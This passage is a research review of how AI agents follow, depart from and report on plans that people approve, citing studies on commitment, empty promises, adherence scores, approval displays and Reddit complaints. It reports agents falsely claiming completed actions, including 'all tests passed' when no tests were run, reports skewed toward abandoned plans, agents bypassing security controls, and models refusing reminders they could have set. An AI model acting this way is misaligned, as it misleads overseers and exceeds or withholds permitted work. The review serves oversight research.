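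Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model makes its decision at the point where the text announces it. The experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, which moved around a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, the researchers made it answer immediately and recorded which of the four possible moves it preferred. They took the choice to be fixed at the point after which the preferred move no longer changed.

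In the median decision, the model's preferred move settled 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that, the model changed its preference six times on average. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also stated the choice explicitly. The preference had settled before that statement in all but about one in a thousand of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had therefore usually chosen its move well before it stated the choice, and the reasoning in between didn't change the move.

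Yet the text did affect the choice. When the researchers gave the model the first part of its reasoning from a different decision, it gave the move from that other decision an average probability of 60–67%, against 13–17% for its original move. They also added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the preferred move every time when the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was 95% or more. A neutral sentence changed it in under 10% of cases.

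A choice that one added sentence can reverse, without giving the model any new information about the grid, is not stable in Bratman's sense. The experiment doesn't show that a line in a web page or a tool's output could displace a step of a plan that someone has approved in the same way. Each choice concerned one move, and the model saw the current grid but none of its earlier moves, so it had no plan to carry from one move to the next. Okcu and colleagues also say that they use "commitment" only as a label for what they measured, not as evidence of anything like human intention.

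### Promises without means and goals out of reach

The agent might end Monday's message with "I'll check the site on Sunday morning." If its software runs only when the approver writes to it, it won't check the site unless she writes to it that morning. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call such a promise empty in *Empty Commitments*. In the planning theory, it is a failure of means-end coherence because the agent has stated an end but has no means of achieving it.

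Researchers gave models 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." Four openly available models, small by current standards at 8 to 14 billion parameters, had no tools for acting later and no information about whether they would run again. They failed in 45.9% of replies, promising something that couldn't happen in 37.2% and falsely saying they had already done something in 8.7%.

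When given a tool for scheduling tasks, the small models failed in 14.8% of replies. Some of these failures were promises the models could have kept. Excluding replies that mainly asked the user a question, the models didn't call the scheduling tool for 7.6% of the promises that needed it.

Telling the models when they would run and what they could remember reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they could schedule tasks. A stricter instruction, to call the right tool or admit that the task was impossible, prevented more failures but led the models to refuse requests for reminders they could have set. The models stopped making some promises, but neither instruction made them reliably use the scheduling tool to do what they promised.

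The failure rates depend on an automatic judge that was more likely to report a failure wrongly than to miss one. Tang and colleagues estimate that at least 31.5% of the small models' replies would still count as failures if every such disagreement with the human labels were resolved in the models' favour.

An agent can also adopt a goal that nobody could reach. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, ten of them impossible. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the agent, that determined which actions were possible at each point and whether any plan would work. Across 1,800 runs with four language models, the agents recognised an impossible task less than 10% of the time. Bratman's rule against intending what one believes to be impossible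 doesn't help here, because the agents mostly never formed that belief. Someone asked to approve a plan for one of the impossible tasks would usually get no warning from the agent.

The other 40 tasks show a gap between writing a plan and carrying one out. When a model had to write a complete plan in advance, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of them. When an agent acted step by step, with tools for inspecting the current situation, the best result was 40%. Acting step by step can't be harder if the agent has enough actions, because it could look up the task, write the whole plan as before and then follow it. But the agents mostly acted without looking at the situation first. Trying something that wasn't possible at that point ended the run, and most failed runs ended that way. A web host would often return an error and let the agent try again, so the charity's agent might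 do better than 40%, at least on steps it can repeat.

### How far the results apply to current frontier models

Most of these models are small, mid-sized or old. Liu and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. Oota and colleagues used three models from 2026, but none is its developer's most capable. Tang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the only current frontier model named here. Without tools, it failed in 4.4% of replies, compared with 45.9% for the small models, and never claimed to have done something it hadn't. With a scheduling tool, it failed to make the necessary call for 1.2% of its promises. It mostly declined, explained what it couldn't do, or asked a question first. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own, and it ran under slightly different settings.

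These results are encouraging about promises, but they give little evidence about whether the model would hold to a five-step plan for a week, because each test lasted a single turn. In the other studies Tang and colleagues discuss, the agent could have done what it promised, but it accepted an instruction and violated it in the same turn, broke a promise when it gained by doing so, or wrote a report that did not match the log of its actions.

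More capable models won't necessarily follow plans more closely. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Its failed runs complied with the standard plan slightly more than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. If a more capable model is better at telling when a step is unnecessary, it may depart from its plan more often with good reason, and an adherence score would count those departures against it.

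### What each score counts as a departure

Liu and colleagues multiply three numbers and take the cube root:

score = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once. Order is the largest share of phases whose first occurrences come in the planned sequence. Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent does something that isn't in the plan. Suppose the charity's agent backs up the records first and tests the site only after the switch. It covers all five planned phases, four of the five are in sequence, and the backup adds a sixth phase. The score is (1 × 4/5 × 5/6)^(1/3) = 0.87.

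Oota and colleagues' check is binary. An agent keeps the structure only if it carries out every step in order, though it may add others.

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether an agent adhered to its plan, by comparing the plan with the record of what the agent did. The agent's actions must strictly match each planned step, so an omitted step counts as a departure. If the agent replans, the judge compares its actions with the new steps. The paper also scores other qualities, each with its own judge. On a set of research tasks, the judges together found 267 of the 281 errors that people had marked, but this doesn't show how accurate the adherence judge is alone.

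Here is how the three definitions apply to some choices the charity's agent might make, with each of the five steps treated as a phase:

| What the agent does | Liu and colleagues | Oota and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a backup | 0.94 | Kept | Depends on the judge |
| Tests only after the switch | 0.93 | Not kept | Departure |
| Skips the test | 0.86 | Not kept | Departure |
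| Drops the test from its plan, then follows the new plan | 0.86 | Not kept | Followed |
| Copies the records through a company that keeps them | 1.00 | Kept | Followed |

The third judge gives full marks for adherence to the agent that drops the test from its plan. Jia and colleagues have a separate judge for plan quality, which may fault the new plan, but neither judge checks whether the agent was entitled to change it. This suits a developer looking for errors in an agent that works alone, but someone who approved a plan that included the test would want to know that the agent had removed it.

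The last row is worse for her, because all three scores are perfect for an agent that hands donors' details to an outside company, while the first is lower for one that makes a harmless backup. The scores record whether the agent did something that counts as copying, but the approver objects to how it copied. Buying the server and the tool for £210 would also get 1.00 on Liu and colleagues' score, as would switching on Friday, because the phases have no prices or dates. None of the three scores measures whether a refinement stays within the plan.

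To test that, researchers would need plans that people had approved and a record of which ways of filling the gaps those people would accept. Zhu and Wang's checker comes closer than any of these scores, but they did not test it on such plans.

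## What approvers take in and what they object to

On Monday the approver accepted the words "switch the web address", but the same action has many other true descriptions. It sends the charity's visitors to another company's servers, and it may take the donation form offline for a while. If the agent makes the switch by handing the address's settings to the new host without copying the mail settings across, the switch also stops the charity's email.

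The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe discussed this feature of action in *Intention* (1957). A man sawing a plank may also be sawing oak, making a squeaky noise and sawing one of Smith's planks. All of these describe one action, but he may know what he is doing under one description and not under another. If he doesn't know that the plank is Smith's, he intentionally saws a plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank.

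Accepting a plan works in a similar way. The approver accepted the switch, which stops the email, but she didn't necessarily accept stopping the email. This is true whether the agent intended the email to stop or only expected it to.

Without some limit, this point would release the approver from almost everything, because she read only five short steps and any way of carrying them out can be described in endless ways. She can't disown the switch just because nobody told her it would happen during a football match. A reasonable limit is that the point applies only if the missing description would have given her a reason to refuse or change the plan, and the agent could have known that. The loss of the charity's email meets both conditions.

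### One request, described four ways

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how the amount of detail in an approval request affects how much approvers notice. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request sounds harmless, but sending the file would also send the auditor the raw invoice rows, which the user has forbidden.

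They recruited 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
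| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The first two displays left out the user's instructions, so people using them could not check a request against what the user had forbidden. Only the last two rows present the same facts in different ways. After statistical adjustment, the fullest display reduced forbidden approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The experiment gives good evidence that approvers need the facts, and weaker evidence that a better description of the same facts helps. The volunteers were also judging single actions in someone else's invented work. The approver of a partial plan has less information, since many of the actions don't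 exist yet.

### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) distinguished planning together with an agent from monitoring it as it works. Planning together lets the approver correct mistakes before they do harm, but only if she can find them.

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now an old model, and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. The researchers chose the tasks so that the assistant's plans were sound for three and flawed for the other three. About half the participants could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the plan ran, and the rest could not change it.

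Editing improved one flawed plan, made little difference to another and made the third worse. It also made all three sound plans slightly worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, so most of them were paying some attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an eye-tracking study of programmers, distinguishes how careful people think they are, what they do to check an agent's work, and whether they find and fix the defect. Participants in the study by He and colleagues did a good deal of checking but did not often find and fix the defect.

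The plan that improved was for a user who wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. It put both transactions in one step, but the agent turned each step into a single action, so it carried out only one. None of the people who couldn't edit the plan got the right result, and only 10–13% of those who could edit it did. The tutorial had explained that each step becomes one action. But the step reads correctly as English, and people can see the mistake only if they consider how the agent will carry it out.

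The researchers also asked people whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, the published figures average about 87% for both the flawed plans and the sound ones.

The assistant's plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3–6% of runs when it worked alone and in 22–23% when people could correct each action. No reviewer could have found this error in the plan, because the assistant made it while filling in a step. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong value in a low-level action.

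One remedy is to make the plan more specific. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants in eight sessions could rewrite the messages, including plans, that agents passed to one another. Their most common edit was to add more specific instructions. However, they were trying to repair failures they had already seen, while someone approving a plan before it runs has to guess which gap will matter.

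Another remedy is to check with her during the work. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. But too many requests can lead people to accept them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both identify this approval fatigue as a central weakness of approving each action.

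### What an agent's final report leaves out

An approver who has been away all week will learn about the move mostly from the agent's message on Sunday. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines such messages in 5,851 coding sessions by developers working on their own projects. It compares the agent's stated plan and final report with a log of its actions, which the surrounding software records without the agent's involvement.

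On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The figure is low largely because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The method also matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated every page" counts as mentioning only one edit. The approver needs to hear about the actions that departed from her plan, not every action, and the study did not measure how often reports mention those departures.

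It did measure whether reports resemble the plan or the work. The researchers sorted planned steps, actions and claims into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and computed a "repair index":

repair index = *C*(report, plan) − *C*(report, log)

Here *C* is the share of the report's claims that also appear, in the same order, in the other record. Suppose an agent plans to read the settings, write a page and run a test. It reads the settings and writes the page but never runs the test, then reports that it wrote the page and ran the test. Both claims match the plan, so the first term is 1. Only one matches the log, so the second term is 1/2. The index is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

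Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55).

Part of that rise comes from how the index is defined. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the index cannot be above zero. Larger departures from the plan allow larger values, so some correlation would be likely even if agents did not favour the plan in their reports. The result is consistent with agents describing abandoned plans as though they had followed them, but it is weaker evidence of this than the correlation suggests.

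Two of the study's measurements relied on a language model. The model extracted planned steps from what agents wrote, and this passed a check against human judgement. It also judged whether the log supported claims that simple rules could not match to an action, but these judgements failed the check. On 99 such claims, the model accepted 67% and a person accepted 36%, and their agreement was poor (kappa = 0.185). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from their estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support. Some of the claims checked by hand were plainly wrong. In one report, an agent stated that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them.

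Giving the approver the full log may not solve this. Several practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they skip the reasoning that agents display, or give up on it, because there is too much of it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface meant to help people find errors in a record of an agent's actions. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, people found errors faster but had more false confidence.

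How far the agent departed from the plan also did not predict whether developers later changed the agent's code. Many of these departures may have been harmless, or the developers may not have known about them.

### Complaints about agents that strayed

People do complain about agents' failures when they notice them. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 4,367 described at least one failure in how an agent carried out delegated work, and together they contained 6,623 failures in 23 categories.

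Departures from an expected course made up 11.5% of failures. This category includes breaking a plan that the agent proposed and the user "tacitly accepted", but also skipping a check that any user would expect, so departures from approved plans alone must make up a smaller share. Failures to adapt a plan when circumstances changed made up 0.5%, or about one for every 22 departures.

People choose what to post, and an agent that abandons an agreed plan makes a better story than one that sticks to a bad one, so the posts don't show that approvers want more rigid agents. Departing from a plan and failing to adapt can also overlap. In one scenario for failing to adapt, an agent that processes refunds starts editing the refund records directly when its usual method stops working, which is also a departure.

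A language model labelled the posts. In a sample of 95 that people had also labelled, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures. Most of the posts came from communities centred on coding or on running models at home. The Reddit counts are also a poor guide to how common each failure is. In a survey of 73 experienced users, the number who had experienced each failure had almost no relation to its ranking on Reddit.

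In the same survey, people generally gave the highest severity ratings to the kinds of failure they thought were hardest to notice, such as bypassing security controls or taking a consequential step without asking. If they are right, approvers who rely on noticing problems could miss some of the most serious ones. But 178 of the 365 ratings came from people who said they had never experienced the failure they were rating, and people who had experienced a failure rated it less severe, so some of the pattern may reflect what people imagine. However, someone whose agent bypassed a security control without her knowledge would also report no experience of it.

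### Regret after a successful task

An approver can also object when the work is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five tasks. In one, the agent drafted and sent an email to a professor. Most students rated the email adequate or good, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. They call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted beyond what the user would have authorised, even though it made no error.

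Students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. The lowest average was for checking which file to submit as a final assignment, although the researchers had rated that task as having the highest stakes. In that task, the agent only gave an answer, which the student could check before submitting anything. With the email, the agent took an action that other people could see and nobody could undo. Eight students were also surprised that the agent had saved their schedule as a file without telling them.

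But the task included sending the email, so it is not clear that the agent overstepped. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still wanted to see it first, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The student had accepted "send an email to the professor" but objected to the agent sending that email unseen. The charity's approver could make the same objection about "tell the staff".

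The study can't show how common this regret is. After each task, participants answered a question about its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.70 against at least 4.30 for the others, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. All participants did the tasks in the same order, used the same agent, which showed no preview, and knew the email was going to a test account.

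### Inferring an approval from what people notice and regret

None of these studies directly measures what people agreed to when they accepted a plan. Failing to notice a flaw isn't the same as accepting it. The people who trusted the currency plan accepted two transactions and did not want the agent to carry out only one. Silence afterwards is just as hard to interpret. If the charity's agent used the outside service that keeps donor records and reported only "records copied", the approver's silence would show that she didn't know about the service.

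Objections are more informative, but people can object to something their approval covered. A student who regrets an email may have authorised it and learned to ask for a preview next time. An approver can also change her mind, or dislike the outcome of a choice she left to the agent.

A better method would be to ask people about particular refinements. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants see the actions that an assistant carried out and rate each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Researchers could ask the same question about how an agent fills the gaps in an approved plan. They could ask it before the agent acts as well as afterwards, to get answers that the outcome hasn't influenced.

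The answers would still depend on how the request is described. Someone may agree to "copy the records with a free service" but refuse "copy the records with a free service that keeps a copy". An experiment can show that the extra words change her answer. Surveys of approvers' reactions can't settle on their own whether the agent should have included those words on Monday, because that depends on what approvers are entitled to know.
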